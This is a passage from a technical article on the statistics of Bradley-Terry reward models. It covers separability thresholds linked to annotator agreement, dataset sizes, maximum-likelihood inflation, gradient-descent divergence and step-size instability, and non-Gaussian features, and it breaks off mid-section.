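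The last column can be used to estimate the threshold from the disagreement rate. The threshold is the disagreement rate times a factor that starts at 1 for coin flips and approaches about 1.27 for very strong preferences. If two annotators disagree on 20% of pairs, a linear reward model has no finite fit once p/n reaches about 0.24.

The two verdicts have to come from different people. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators who each add a personal bias to a response's true reward and then choose deterministically. The noise comes from drawing an annotator at random. Under these assumptions, an annotator who sees the same pair twice gives the same verdict twice, so the consistency of individual annotators carries no information about γ.

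Some reported statistics also don't fit the formula. Many papers give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, often gives extra weight to large disagreements, and is unrelated to the dimension ratio κ. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, reports human agreement of 67.0% on a leave-one-out measure, which is not exactly the pairwise rate either. Agreement ranges from 59.5% to 74.3% across its task categories, so a single γ for a mixed dataset averages over tasks with very different levels of agreement.

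### An example from InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Rounding to 73% gives γ ≈ 2.4 and h ≈ 0.31, so a linear model on 4,096 frozen features would need about 13,000 independent pairs for a finite fit. The margin of error changes this by about 700 pairs either way. A second group of labelers, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which corresponds to γ ≈ 3 and about 15,000 pairs.

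With 80,000 pairs, the same model has κ = 0.051. The data would be separable only if γ were near 20, which means 96% agreement. Human annotators agree far less often than that on open-ended requests. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) verified every pair and gave annotators a rubric, and double-blind agreement was still only around 80%.

### What agreement misses

Agreement between annotators reflects everything they respond to in common, but the threshold depends only on the part that a linear function of the features can predict. For example, annotators may agree that one answer contains a factual error when no direction in the embedding represents that error, in which case their shared judgment is noise in the linear model.

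The size of the effect can be estimated. Suppose the true difference is the sum of a linear part with standard deviation γ_L and an independent Gaussian part with standard deviation τ that the features do not capture. Averaging the logistic curve over the second part flattens it, and a standard approximation gives an effective signal strength of

γ_L / √(1 + πτ²/8).

With γ = 2.4 and half the variance in each part, γ_L and τ are both about 1.7 and the effective signal strength is about 1.2. The threshold rises from 0.31 to about 0.42, so fitting the 4,096 weights takes fewer than 10,000 pairs instead of 13,000. Two annotators still agree 73% of the time, so a team that uses raw agreement in the formula will tend to overestimate how much data it needs.

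Held-out accuracy gives a second estimate of γ, with the opposite bias. If γ were 2.4, a model with exactly the true reward would predict about 80% of individual verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 69.6% of verdicts from labelers outside the training data, which is the accuracy of a perfect linear model with γ of about 1.2. Some of the shortfall comes from estimation error rather than missing features, so 1.2 is too low if anything. The two estimates put the required number of pairs somewhere between 10,000 and 13,000. Ouyang and colleagues trained the whole network, and a linear model on frozen features would probably have predicted less well.

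Cleaning the labels lowers the threshold again. HelpSteer2-Preference collected judgments from three to five annotators per pair and averaged the three most similar. It dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three were far apart, and then the 22% of samples with an average near zero. These steps raised weighted Cohen's kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. Averaging alone has a large effect. At γ = 2.4, one annotator goes against the true reward in 19.5% of pairs, while a majority of three independent annotators does so in about 14%, an error rate that a single annotator would reach only with γ between 3 and 5. Dropping the contested pairs removes more of the contradictions that prevent separation and also reduces n. The relevant agreement rate is therefore that of the final labels, which few papers report.

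### Current datasets

The widths of current models give a range for p. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes text-embedding models with 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions. Users can choose a shorter output, so p is partly a design decision. For a reward model built on a frozen language model, p is the width of the last layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists this width as 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 8,192 for the 70B and 16,384 for the 405B.

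Dataset sizes vary far more. Among the small ones, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts, and HelpSteer2-Preference has 6,766 training pairs. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 votes comparing AI-built websites, with ties removed. MultiPref, as *ResponseRank* (2025) prepared it, has 9,846 comparisons with four annotations each. *ResponseRank* samples one annotation per comparison and ignores ties, which make up 26% of annotations, so about 7,250 usable pairs remain before the test split.

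Among mid-sized datasets, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has 40,476 samples, including ties that are left out of training, and Skywork Reward Preference 80K, from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), has 81,973 pairs. Both were still in use in November 2026, when *RightDiff* (2026) trained a reward model with them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists older sets in a popular mixture, including 115,396 pairs from HH-RLHF-Helpful and 340,025 from UltraFeedback. Skywork-Reward-V2 is built on 26 million pairs, far more than any of these sets.

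In the table, the last column gives the agreement rate above which 4,096 weights have no finite fit, assuming Gaussian features and independent pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | κ with 1,024 features | κ with 4,096 | κ with 8,192 | No finite fit with 4,096 if agreement exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative-framework pairs | 5,386 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1.52 | any rate |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 6,766 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.21 | any rate |
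| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.19 | any rate |
| MultiPref without ties | about 7,250 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.13 | any rate |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 92% |
| Skywork 80K | 81,973 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 96% |
| HH-RLHF-Helpful | 115,396 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 97% |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | 0.00004 | 0.00016 | 0.0003 | 99.99% |

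With 4,096 features, the four small datasets have κ above 1/2, where even coin-flip verdicts are almost surely separable, so there is no need to estimate γ. With 1,024 features, κ falls to between 0.14 and 0.19, and whether a finite fit exists depends on how clean the labels are. At κ = 0.15, there is no finite fit once agreement exceeds about 88%. That is too high for raw human verdicts, but a heavily filtered set like HelpSteer2-Preference might reach it.

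The normative-framework pairs are a special case because an expert wrote the preferred answer in 91% of them. A feature that detects human-written text might rank nearly all of those pairs correctly, whatever the experts thought of the content. The signal strength would then be very high but have little to do with human preferences, and even 1,024 features could be enough for separation.

HelpSteer3-Preference shows the effect of a larger base model. With 4,096 features, the dataset is well inside the region where a finite fit exists. With 8,192, the limit is about 84% agreement. Dropping ties lowers that limit, and filtered labels could plausibly exceed it. With the 16,384 features of the 405B model, κ is at least 0.40, and agreement of about 63% would already rule out a finite fit. A team can therefore lose the finite fit by upgrading its frozen model while keeping the same dataset.

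Human agreement is the wrong measure of signal strength for the Skywork set, because another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 59,539 of its pairs (73%) and GPT-4 labelled another 8,504. ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. These labels contain no random disagreement. If ArmoRM's score were a linear function of the features in use, those pairs would be separable at any n. Otherwise the contradictions come entirely from the mismatch between ArmoRM's score and a linear one, which no agreement statistic measures. For machine-labelled data, the linear program for separation is a much better guide than the formula.

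Published experiments with frozen models sometimes use far fewer comparisons than the full datasets contain. Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, on subsets of a dataset with 76,300 pairs. κ was 2.56 with 800 pairs and 0.64 with 3,200, so their unpenalized baseline model almost certainly had no finite optimum in either case. On the full dataset, κ would have been 0.027.

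### When training changes the whole network

When developers train all the parameters of a reward model, using the parameter count as p does not show whether the model has a finite fit. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters for 26 million pairs, which would put κ between 23 and about 300. Values this large would seem to rule out a finite fit for any large reward model to date, and that conclusion may be true, but the parameter count does not establish it.

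The threshold applies to scores that are linear in the trained weights, because otherwise the number of weights does not determine how many lists of verdicts a model can reproduce. For example, suppose each response is described by a single number u and compared with a reference response that has u = 0. The nonlinear score A·sin(ωu) has only two parameters, yet for suitably chosen values of u it can reproduce any list of verdicts of any length. But no scoring function, even one with a billion parameters, can reproduce every verdict if two annotators gave opposite verdicts on the same pair, or if the verdicts form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

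Using the width of the last layer for p doesn't work either. The proof of the threshold assumes that the features do not depend on the verdicts, so apart from the true reward, any direction that fits the verdicts does so by chance. When training also adjusts the inner layers, it can shape the features to fit the verdicts. A network with 4,096 features in its last layer may then separate far more pairs than 4,096 fixed features could. The same applies, on a smaller scale, to the small neural networks that Sun and colleagues place on top of frozen embeddings.

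A network can always leave its inner layers unchanged, so if κ for frozen features is above the threshold, full training almost certainly has no finite fit either. The 70B model that the HelpSteer2-Preference team trained has a frozen κ of 1.21, so its likelihood almost certainly has no finite maximizer. But we can't infer from a frozen κ below the threshold whether full training has a finite fit. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, their 6-billion-parameter reward model overfitted in a single pass. Neither the width of its last layer nor its total number of parameters would have predicted when it would overfit.

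## What the fitted weights do on each side of the threshold

When κ is below h(γ), a finite fit almost certainly exists, but the fitted weights can still be far from the true ones. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) calculated how far, using the threshold theorem's setting restricted to independent features.

### Finite weights that are too large

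Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features, so κ = 0.2, and set γ to √5 ≈ 2.24. This κ is well below the threshold of about 0.326 at that signal strength, but the fitted weights still clustered around 1.5 times the true weights. They also varied more than classical theory predicts. In units where the true weights have a typical size of 5, the fitted value of a weight whose true value is zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75 over 10,000 repetitions, compared with the classical prediction of 2.66.

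The extra scatter causes too many false positives in significance tests. Features with no effect received p-values below 5% in 10.8% of cases, and p-values below 0.01% almost fourteen times as often as they should. A team testing whether response length influences its annotators could easily find an effect that doesn't exist.

Three equations predict these numbers from κ and γ alone. They are easiest to read in terms of score gaps. Take a pair that the model has not trained on. Its true gap, preferred minus rejected, is γV, with V as in the formula for h. The fitted model gives it the gap

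G₀ = αγV + √κ·νZ,

where Z is an independent standard Gaussian variable. The inflation factor α is the average ratio of fitted to true weights. The noise level ν is the standard deviation of a weight whose true value is zero, in units where each feature has variance 1/n. (Sur and Candès write σ for the noise level, but σ already stands for the logistic curve here.) Now add the pair to the training data. The fit raises its gap to

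G = G₀ + λr, where r = σ(−G).

The number r is the probability that the model still gives to the opposite verdict, and λ measures how far a single pair can move its own gap. The three unknowns α, ν and λ solve

- E[V·r] = 0,
- κ²ν² = λ²·E[r²],
- κ = E[λr(1−r) / (1 + λr(1−r))].

Each pair pulls the weights toward its own difference vector with strength r. At the maximum, these pulls cancel along the true reward, which gives E[V·r] = 0. Along a feature with no effect, the pulls add up at random, and the curvature of the log-likelihood, κ/λ, limits how far they move the weight. This gives the equation for ν. The fraction in the last equation is the pair's leverage, or how much the pair determines its own fitted gap. The leverages of the n pairs sum to p, so their average is p/n = κ.

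For κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, the solution has α = 1.499 and ν = 4.744, in line with the simulations. For κ = 0.1, it has α = 1.168 and ν = 3.347. The equations describe a limit but are already accurate for modest datasets. Across 68,000 simulated fits with κ = 0.1, the average inflation was 1.170 with 200 features and 1.168 with 800.

These two cases have five and ten observations per weight, which textbooks often treat as safe. They also resemble a real dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, which has κ = 0.10 with 4,096 features and κ = 0.20 with 8,192. A value of γ = √5 corresponds to annotators who agree 72% of the time. The last three columns of the table follow from α and ν.

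| κ | Comparisons per weight | Inflation α | Standard deviation of fitted log-odds | Wrong predictions of new verdicts | Actual frequency of verdicts given 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very many | 1 | 2.24 | 21% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.17 | 2.82 | 23% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.50 | 3.97 | 26% | 76% |
| approaching 0.326 | 3.1 | unbounded | unbounded | 33% | 50% |

The probabilities deteriorate faster than the ranking as κ increases. At κ = 0.2, the model makes about a quarter more mistakes than the true reward would. But it assigns a probability above 95% to one outcome on 46% of new pairs, when the true reward would justify that on only 19%.

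Dividing the weights by α centres them on the true values but doesn't correct the probabilities, because the random errors in 800 weights also add to the score gaps. After the division, the fitted log-odds still have a standard deviation of 2.65 instead of 2.24. Making the log-odds right on average at κ = 0.2 requires dividing by about 2.1.

### What happens as κ approaches the threshold

The inflation factor grows without bound as κ approaches the threshold h(γ), and the three equations have a unique solution only below it. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024) point out in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* that corrections based on these equations therefore stop working at the threshold, though some penalized estimates stay finite beyond it.

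The threshold follows from the equations when the weights become very large. A pair with a large positive G₀ then has r close to 0 and almost no effect on the fit. For a pair with a negative G₀, the fit moves the gap back near zero, so λr ≈ −G₀. With this value of λr, the condition E[V·r] = 0 becomes the condition for the best multiple t in the formula for h, and the equation for ν becomes κ = h(γ).

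Unlike the existence theorem, the leverage equation shows that h(γ) is also the error rate of the fitted direction at the point where the MLE disappears. Pairs with r near 0 have no leverage, and pairs whose gap the fit had to raise to zero have leverage close to 1. So at the threshold, κ equals the share of pairs with negative G₀, which are the new verdicts the model would predict wrongly. With γ = √5, a model just past the threshold ranks every training pair correctly but gets about 33% of new verdicts wrong.

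This also explains the 50% in the last row of the table. When typical gaps are very large, a fitted gap of only 3 is barely distinguishable from a tie.

### Direction and length at a fixed sample size

Chardon and colleagues bound the errors without taking a limit. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, so that the true weight vector has length γ, and suppose γ is at least 1. Once n exceeds a constant multiple of γp, the MLE satisfies, with high probability and up to constant factors,

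- error in direction ≤ √(p/(γn)),
- error in length ≤ √(γ³p/n).

Stronger preferences therefore make the direction of the weight vector easier to estimate and its length harder. Verdicts are informative about the length only when they are uncertain, which happens when the true gap is not much larger than 1. Up to a constant, this holds for about a fraction 1/γ of pairs. The responses in these pairs are nearly tied, so lengthening the weight vector by 1 changes the gap by only about 1/γ. Information grows with the square of that change, so the total information about the length is of order n/γ³. Tilting the weight vector by the same amount changes the gaps of these pairs much more, so the information about the direction falls only as 1/γ.

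The bound on the length was not the best possible. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, improved it to √(γ³/n) + γ²p/n, ignoring logarithms. They proved that no method can avoid the √(γ³/n), even if it knows the true direction. The γ²p/n seems to be a systematic overestimate specific to maximum likelihood. By expanding the equations of Sur and Candès for small κ, they found that the fitted length exceeds the true one by approximately

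κ / (2γ·E[X²σ′(γX)]),

where X is a standard Gaussian variable and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. In simulations with between 4,000 and 64,000 observations, the average excess was close to this value. There is still no proof that the MLE must have a bias of this order at a fixed sample size. Chen and Mazumdar also constructed an estimator without the bias, which uses separate parts of the data to find the direction, estimate the length and correct the estimate.

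The formula is reliable only well below the threshold. For γ = √5, it gives an excess of 0.45 at κ = 0.1 and 0.90 at κ = 0.2, while the full equations give 0.58 and 1.73, respectively.

In the InstructGPT example, with γ ≈ 2.4, 80,000 pairs and 4,096 features, κ is about one sixth of the threshold. The formula predicts that the fitted weights have length about 2.64, which is 10% too long, and the random error in that length is only about 0.02. The fit is therefore measurably overconfident even with six times as many comparisons as a finite fit requires, and the overconfidence becomes severe long before the weights diverge.

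### Gradient descent when the data are separable

Above the threshold there is no MLE to describe, so the result depends on the training algorithm. Gradient descent repeats the update

w ← w + η·Σ σ(−w·dᵢ)dᵢ,

where η is the step size. Each pair pulls the weights toward its difference vector, and the strength of the pull is the probability that the model gives to the opposite verdict. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed where these updates lead when the separation is complete.

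If a direction v ranks every pair correctly, the weights never converge. Each pair's term in the negative gradient has a positive component along v, so the terms cannot cancel. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still drives their sum to zero, so every term must shrink to zero. This happens only if every score gap goes to infinity. The training loss then tends to zero and the weight vector grows without limit.

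As the gaps grow, almost all movement in the weights comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps. For a large gap g, the pull is close to e^(−g), so a pair with a gap of 20 pulls about 22,000 times less than one with a gap of 10. The weight vector increasingly becomes a sum of positive multiples of the smallest-gap pairs' difference vectors. That property defines the maximum-margin direction, which a support vector machine finds. Gradient descent approaches this direction from any starting point, although the loss has no margin term. Researchers call this an implicit bias of the algorithm.

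The speed follows from the same exponential. Let m be the margin, the smallest score gap that the maximum-margin direction produces per unit of length. When the weight vector has length L, the smallest gap is about mL, so each step lengthens the vector by an amount proportional to e^(−mL). Growth at this rate gives L ≈ log(t)/m after t steps. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues states that

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

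where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and has length 1/m. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than log log t. The loss falls like 1/t, while the error in the direction usually falls only like 1/log t.

Quasi-complete separation needs a more general result, because some of the weights may have finite optimal values. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proved that gradient descent follows a unique ray determined by the data, even when the data are only partly separable. In the earlier quasi-complete example, the ray runs from the origin along the politeness axis, and the weight on politeness grows like log t.

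The maximum-margin direction may have little influence on a training run of ordinary length. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) describes data in which a few rare points make the margin tiny. Early training then follows the much larger margin of the typical points. Preference data are probably similar, because the few labels that contradict the true reward are the hardest to fit and will often determine the margin.

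The direction of the weights can also depend on the optimizer. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, momentum and stochastic gradients led to the same direction as plain gradient descent, but Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, did not.

### Divergence that looks like convergence

In the completely separated example from the beginning, the difference vectors are (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,2). The maximum-margin direction is (1,1), which gives all three pairs the same gap. Gradient descent starts from zero with a step size of 1. The first update multiplies each difference vector by 1/2 and adds the results, giving weights of (0, 1.5). The detail pair, (1,0), now has a gap of 0, so its vector gets the largest multiplier in the second update. That update adds more to detail than to politeness and gives (0.45, 1.78). Once the gaps are large, the weights after t updates are close to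 (log t − 0.21, log t + 0.63).

| Steps | Weights | Length | Total loss | Angle to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | (6.7, 7.5) | 10.1 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 3.4° |
| 10⁶ | (13.6, 14.4) | 19.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7° |
| 10⁹ | (20.5, 21.3) | 29.6 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1° |

Going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the weight vector's length, and doubling it again would take about 10¹² steps. The weights change quickly at first and then hardly at all, just as they do when a finite optimum exists. A program that stops once the loss improves by less than 10⁻⁸ per step would halt after about 14,000 steps and return a weight vector of length 13.8.

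The same slow growth appears in neural networks. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. The length of its weights grew from 13.6 after 50 passes to 27.5 at the end, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003.

The held-out loss gives a clearer sign. If the maximum-margin direction misranks even one held-out pair, the loss on that pair grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector, so the held-out loss eventually rises like log t. With human preferences, some held-out pairs will always be misranked. In the image classifier, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over the same period, while the share of misclassified images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A reward model's held-out loss may therefore rise only because its predictions become more confident, without its ranking getting worse. This is harmless for picking the better of two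 responses but not for training a policy on the scores.

### Three reasons why a fit does not converge

People say that a reward model "fails to converge" in three different situations:

- The data are separable, so no finite optimum exists.
- A finite optimum exists, but the optimizer has not reached it yet.
- A finite optimum exists, but the step size is too large for the optimizer to settle there.

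More steps help only in the second situation, and smaller steps help only in the third. In the first, the options are to change the data, the features or the objective (for example, by adding a penalty), or to accept weights that depend on when training stopped.

A short training run may not show whether the optimum is distant or doesn't exist. Two of the earlier examples differ only slightly in their last difference vector. With (−1,−0.0001) the optimal weight on politeness is 9.9, and with (−1,0) there is no finite optimum. With a step size of 1, the weight is about 6.9 after 1,000 steps in both cases. The weights differ visibly only after tens of thousands of steps, and after a million they are 9.9 and 13.8. Solving the linear program for separation distinguishes the two datasets without any training.

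Far below the threshold, gradient descent settles quickly. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design*, analysed runs that start from zero weights and minimize the average loss per pair. For features with variance 1, γ of at least 1 and any step size between 0.1 and 7.9, the distance from the true weights after t steps is, with high probability, at most

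(1 − c/γ³)^t·γ + C·√(γ⁵p/n),

with universal constants c and C. The part that depends on t shrinks by a fixed factor per step, so the run needs a number of steps of order γ³·log(n/p). The remaining part is the statistical error, which no further training removes. In a simulation with 5,000 observations, 200 features and γ = 4, the distance fell at a roughly constant rate in the early steps, as the bound predicts.

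The factor γ³ arises for the same reason that the length is hard to estimate. The curvature of the loss scales as 1/γ³ along the true direction, compared with 1/γ in all other directions. Gradient descent therefore fits the direction before the length, and stopping early leaves the weights shorter than the MLE.

The theorem requires n to be at least of order γ⁶p·log n, whereas a finite fit requires only order γp. So the theorem does not cover datasets just below the threshold, where the optimum is far away and the loss is nearly flat around it.

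### When the step size is too large

Suppose two annotators compare the same two responses and disagree, and the difference vector has length 1. The MLE gives both responses the same reward. Gradient descent on the average loss converges to this solution if the step size is below 8. With a step size of 10, the score gap ends up alternating indefinitely between +1.78 and −1.78, so the predicted probability that the first response wins alternates between 86% and 14%. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of failure, in which a finite optimum exists but gradient descent does not converge to it.

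Their analysis uses two step-size limits, 2/L and 2/L*, where L is the largest curvature of the loss anywhere and L* is its largest curvature at the optimum. Gradient descent converges from every starting point if the step size is below 2/L. Above 2/L*, the optimum is unstable, and even a run that starts next to it moves away. Both limits are 8 in the example with two annotators. If 99 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, 2/L is still 8, but 2/L* is about 202.

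On two standard classification datasets, Meng and colleagues ran gradient descent from 1,024 random starting points for each step size. The runs converged for step sizes up to about 2/L*. As the step size increased further, the weights alternated between two values, then cycled through longer sequences, and finally moved chaotically. With 12 random examples, four features and a step size of 35, runs from different starting points settled into different cycles, one of two steps and another of eight.

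Gradient descent can also fail to converge at step sizes below 2/L*. With one feature, it converges from every starting point for step sizes up to 1/L*, but for any larger step size Meng and colleagues can construct a dataset on which it ends in a cycle from some starting points. With several features, they can do this even below 1/L*. Their constructions add a few very long feature vectors to otherwise ordinary data. These outliers affect the gradient only in certain regions, where they push the weights back onto the cycle.

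Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, proved that when all vectors have the same length and there is only one feature, gradient descent converges for every step size below 2/L*. This guarantee fails in higher dimensions. They built a dataset with 5,000 features and vectors of equal length on which gradient descent with a step size of 0.95/L* fell into a cycle of 13 steps. The vectors in such examples point in very uneven directions. If they are spread uniformly over the sphere and the data are unlimited, gradient descent converges for all step sizes below 2/L*.

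For Gaussian features, Chen and Mazumdar's analysis of gradient descent covers large step sizes, proportional to γ, under the stricter conditions that the run starts close to the true weights and n is large enough. The distance to the true weights then shrinks by a factor of 1 − c/γ² per step instead of 1 − c/γ³. With 80,000 observations, 100 features and γ = 8, gradient descent with a step size of about 20.6 reached the statistical error within a few steps, much sooner than with a step size of 4.

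The limit of 8 on ordinary steps assumes that n is much larger than p. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the largest curvature is about (1 + √κ)²/4, so at κ = 0.2 the guaranteed range ends near 3.8. Features with a few dominant directions, as embeddings often have, lower this limit much further.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that, on separable data, gradient descent with any constant step size eventually reduces the loss at a rate of 1/t and converges to the maximum-margin direction, even if the loss oscillates at first. Separable data can therefore produce an oscillation that dies out as the loss goes to zero. If the oscillation persists at a constant step size and the loss stays away from zero, the data cannot be completely separated, and the step size needs to change.

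## Features that are not Gaussian

The proof of the threshold uses the Gaussian assumption to fix the distribution of the true reward difference and to make every other direction in feature space behave like independent noise. Real features violate both conditions. Violations in the noise directions usually matter little, but an unusual distribution of the reward difference can change the required number of comparisons by orders of magnitude.

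### The case for universality

Statisticians call a limit universal if it stays the same when non-Gaussian data replace Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) has the most relevant result for separation and covers two kinds of features.

In the first case, the entries of each feature vector are independent with mean zero, tails no heavier than Gaussian, and variances between fixed bounds. If the features of single responses are independent, the feature differences between responses are too, and this case carries over directly to preference data.

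In the second, a random neural network layer computes the features s(Wz) from a Gaussian input vector z, where W is a random matrix and s is a smooth nonlinear function applied to each entry. The assumptions allow tanh but not ReLU, though the authors expect the result to hold for ReLU too. The verdict depends on z only through its component along one direction, and the dimension of z, the number of features and the number of samples all grow in proportion. The theorem covers features of single inputs, so applying it to differences between the features of two responses is an extrapolation.

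In both cases, Montanari and colleagues proved that the maximum margin and the test error of the maximum-margin direction have the same limits as with Gaussian features of matching covariance. The proof is difficult because a margin is a minimum over all pairs, so a single odd pair could determine it. They got around this by rewriting the margin as a weighted average over the pairs with the smallest score gap. The number of such pairs is proportional to n, so no single pair has much weight, and the usual arguments about averages apply.

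The theorem for independent features also restricts the true weights. If the true weight vector has length 1, a typical weight is about 1/√p. Weights much larger than that must contribute a vanishing share of the total squared length, so the largest true weight tends to zero. Without this restriction, a few features could dominate the true reward difference, which then need not be close to Gaussian.

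For random features, the part of the reward that the features don't capture acts as noise and lowers the effective signal strength, as it does for an embedding.

The result is slightly weaker than a universal existence threshold. Above the Gaussian threshold, the margin has a positive limit, so the data are separable. Below it, the margin tends to zero, but the data could still be separable by a tiny margin or quasi-completely separated.

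### Which departures from Gaussianity matter

A more recent paper, *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024), studies feature vectors built from independent factors. A few informative factors have means that depend on the class label, and the rest are noise. The paper finds that if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class, the training and test performance of a penalized classifier depends only on the class means and covariances. The noise factors can have almost any distribution. If an informative factor is not Gaussian within each class, performance generally depends on more than the class means and covariances.

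*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of data. It describes the score of a new input as the sum of the input's projection onto the average fitted weights and an independent Gaussian term from estimation error, so the score is Gaussian only if the projection is. The derivation relies on a conjectured extension of a Gaussian comparison theorem and assumes a penalty on the weights, so it does not directly settle when the MLE exists.

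Whether Gaussian theory works for non-Gaussian features also depends on the loss function. In an example with 30 two-peaked features and 50 observations, Yaakoubi and colleagues found that a Gaussian substitute predicted the error correctly under squared loss, even though the scores were clearly not Gaussian. The prediction failed when they mixed in some absolute loss. So if Gaussian theory agrees well with a least-squares reward model, that is only weak evidence that it will agree with a Bradley-Terry model.

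*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) reports non-universal behavior for random features when the numbers of features and samples grow as the square of the input dimension, rather than in proportion to it.

### A single yes-or-no feature

The failure is easiest to see when every entry of the feature difference x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and only the first feature affects the reward, with weight γ. Chardon and colleagues proved that in this case the MLE exists with probability at most 0.1 if n ≤ 0.1·e^γ. For Gaussian features, a sample size linear in γ is enough.

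The true reward difference is +γ or −γ in every pair, so there are no close pairs. An annotator goes against the true reward with probability 1/(1 + e^γ), which is less than e^(−γ). The probability that this happens at least once in n comparisons is at most n·e^(−γ), which is at most 0.1. If it never happens, the true weights agree with every annotator's choice, so no finite fit exists.

This argument does not depend on the number of features, so at γ = 10 even a model with very few weights will usually have no finite fit to 2,200 comparisons. But at the γ of about 2.4 estimated for InstructGPT's labelers, the bound covers only a single comparison. For ordinary signal strengths, we can use the formula h = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²]. Its proof requires the irrelevant features to be Gaussian, but the reward difference can have almost any distribution. If one yes-or-no feature determines the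 reward and the others are Gaussian, V is +1 with probability σ(γ) and −1 otherwise.

| Signal strength γ | Threshold, Gaussian reward difference | Threshold, yes-or-no feature | Comparisons per weight, yes-or-no feature | Two annotators agree, yes-or-no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.429 | 2.3 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.284 | 3.5 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.159 | 6.3 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.038 | 26 | 98.7% |
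| 10 | about 0.10 | 0.0006 | about 1,700 | 99.99% |

A yes-or-no feature has the same effect on the threshold as an intercept, because both take only the values +1 and −1 after the labels are flipped. Candès and Sur found a threshold of 0.255 for an intercept with 90% positive labels, so the threshold is also 0.255 for a yes-or-no feature with γ = log 9 ≈ 2.2.

The table is less alarming given the agreement rates in its last column, since annotators who agree 98.7% of the time are very rare. Estimating the threshold from agreement is more reliable than estimating it from an assumed γ. At 73% agreement, the threshold is about 0.31 under the Gaussian model and about 0.335 for a yes-or-no feature, so the yes-or-no feature needs slightly fewer comparisons.

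The reason is that annotators contradict the true reward on different kinds of pairs. With a Gaussian reward difference, they do so mostly on close pairs, and a small tilt of the weights can reverse the model's ranking of those pairs. With a yes-or-no feature, they do so only on pairs with a wide gap, whose ranking is harder to reverse. Each contradiction therefore does more to prevent separation, but contradictions become exponentially rarer as γ grows.

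In real preference data, a yes-or-no feature often has the same value for both responses in a pair, and such pairs place no limit on its weight. We therefore compare e^γ with the number of pairs whose responses differ in the feature, which can be far smaller than n.

### Spreading the signal and the margin conditions

If all the sign features instead contribute equally, each with weight γ/√p, the true reward difference is a sum of many small independent terms, which is close to Gaussian. Chardon and colleagues proved that the MLE then behaves almost as it does for Gaussian features, as long as γ is at most of order √p.

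Beyond that point, the discreteness of the features matters again. If p is odd, a sum of p signs can't be zero, so no true reward difference is smaller than γ/√p in absolute value. The same proof then shows that if γ ≥ √p and n ≤ 0.1·exp(γ/√p), the MLE exists with probability at most 0.1. With about 4,100 features, this requires γ to be at least about 64, so the result is irrelevant to human preferences.

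A typical direction is more favorable than one with equal weights. The distribution of its reward difference looks Gaussian down to a scale of 1/p rather than 1/√p, because unequal weights break up the regular spacing of the values. This result covers only the reward difference, and Chardon and colleagues leave open whether the MLE also benefits.

They also gave general conditions under which non-Gaussian features behave like Gaussian ones. Suppose the features have variance 1 and no correlation, and let u be the unit vector in the direction of the true weights. Apart from light tails, there are two conditions, each with some constant c:

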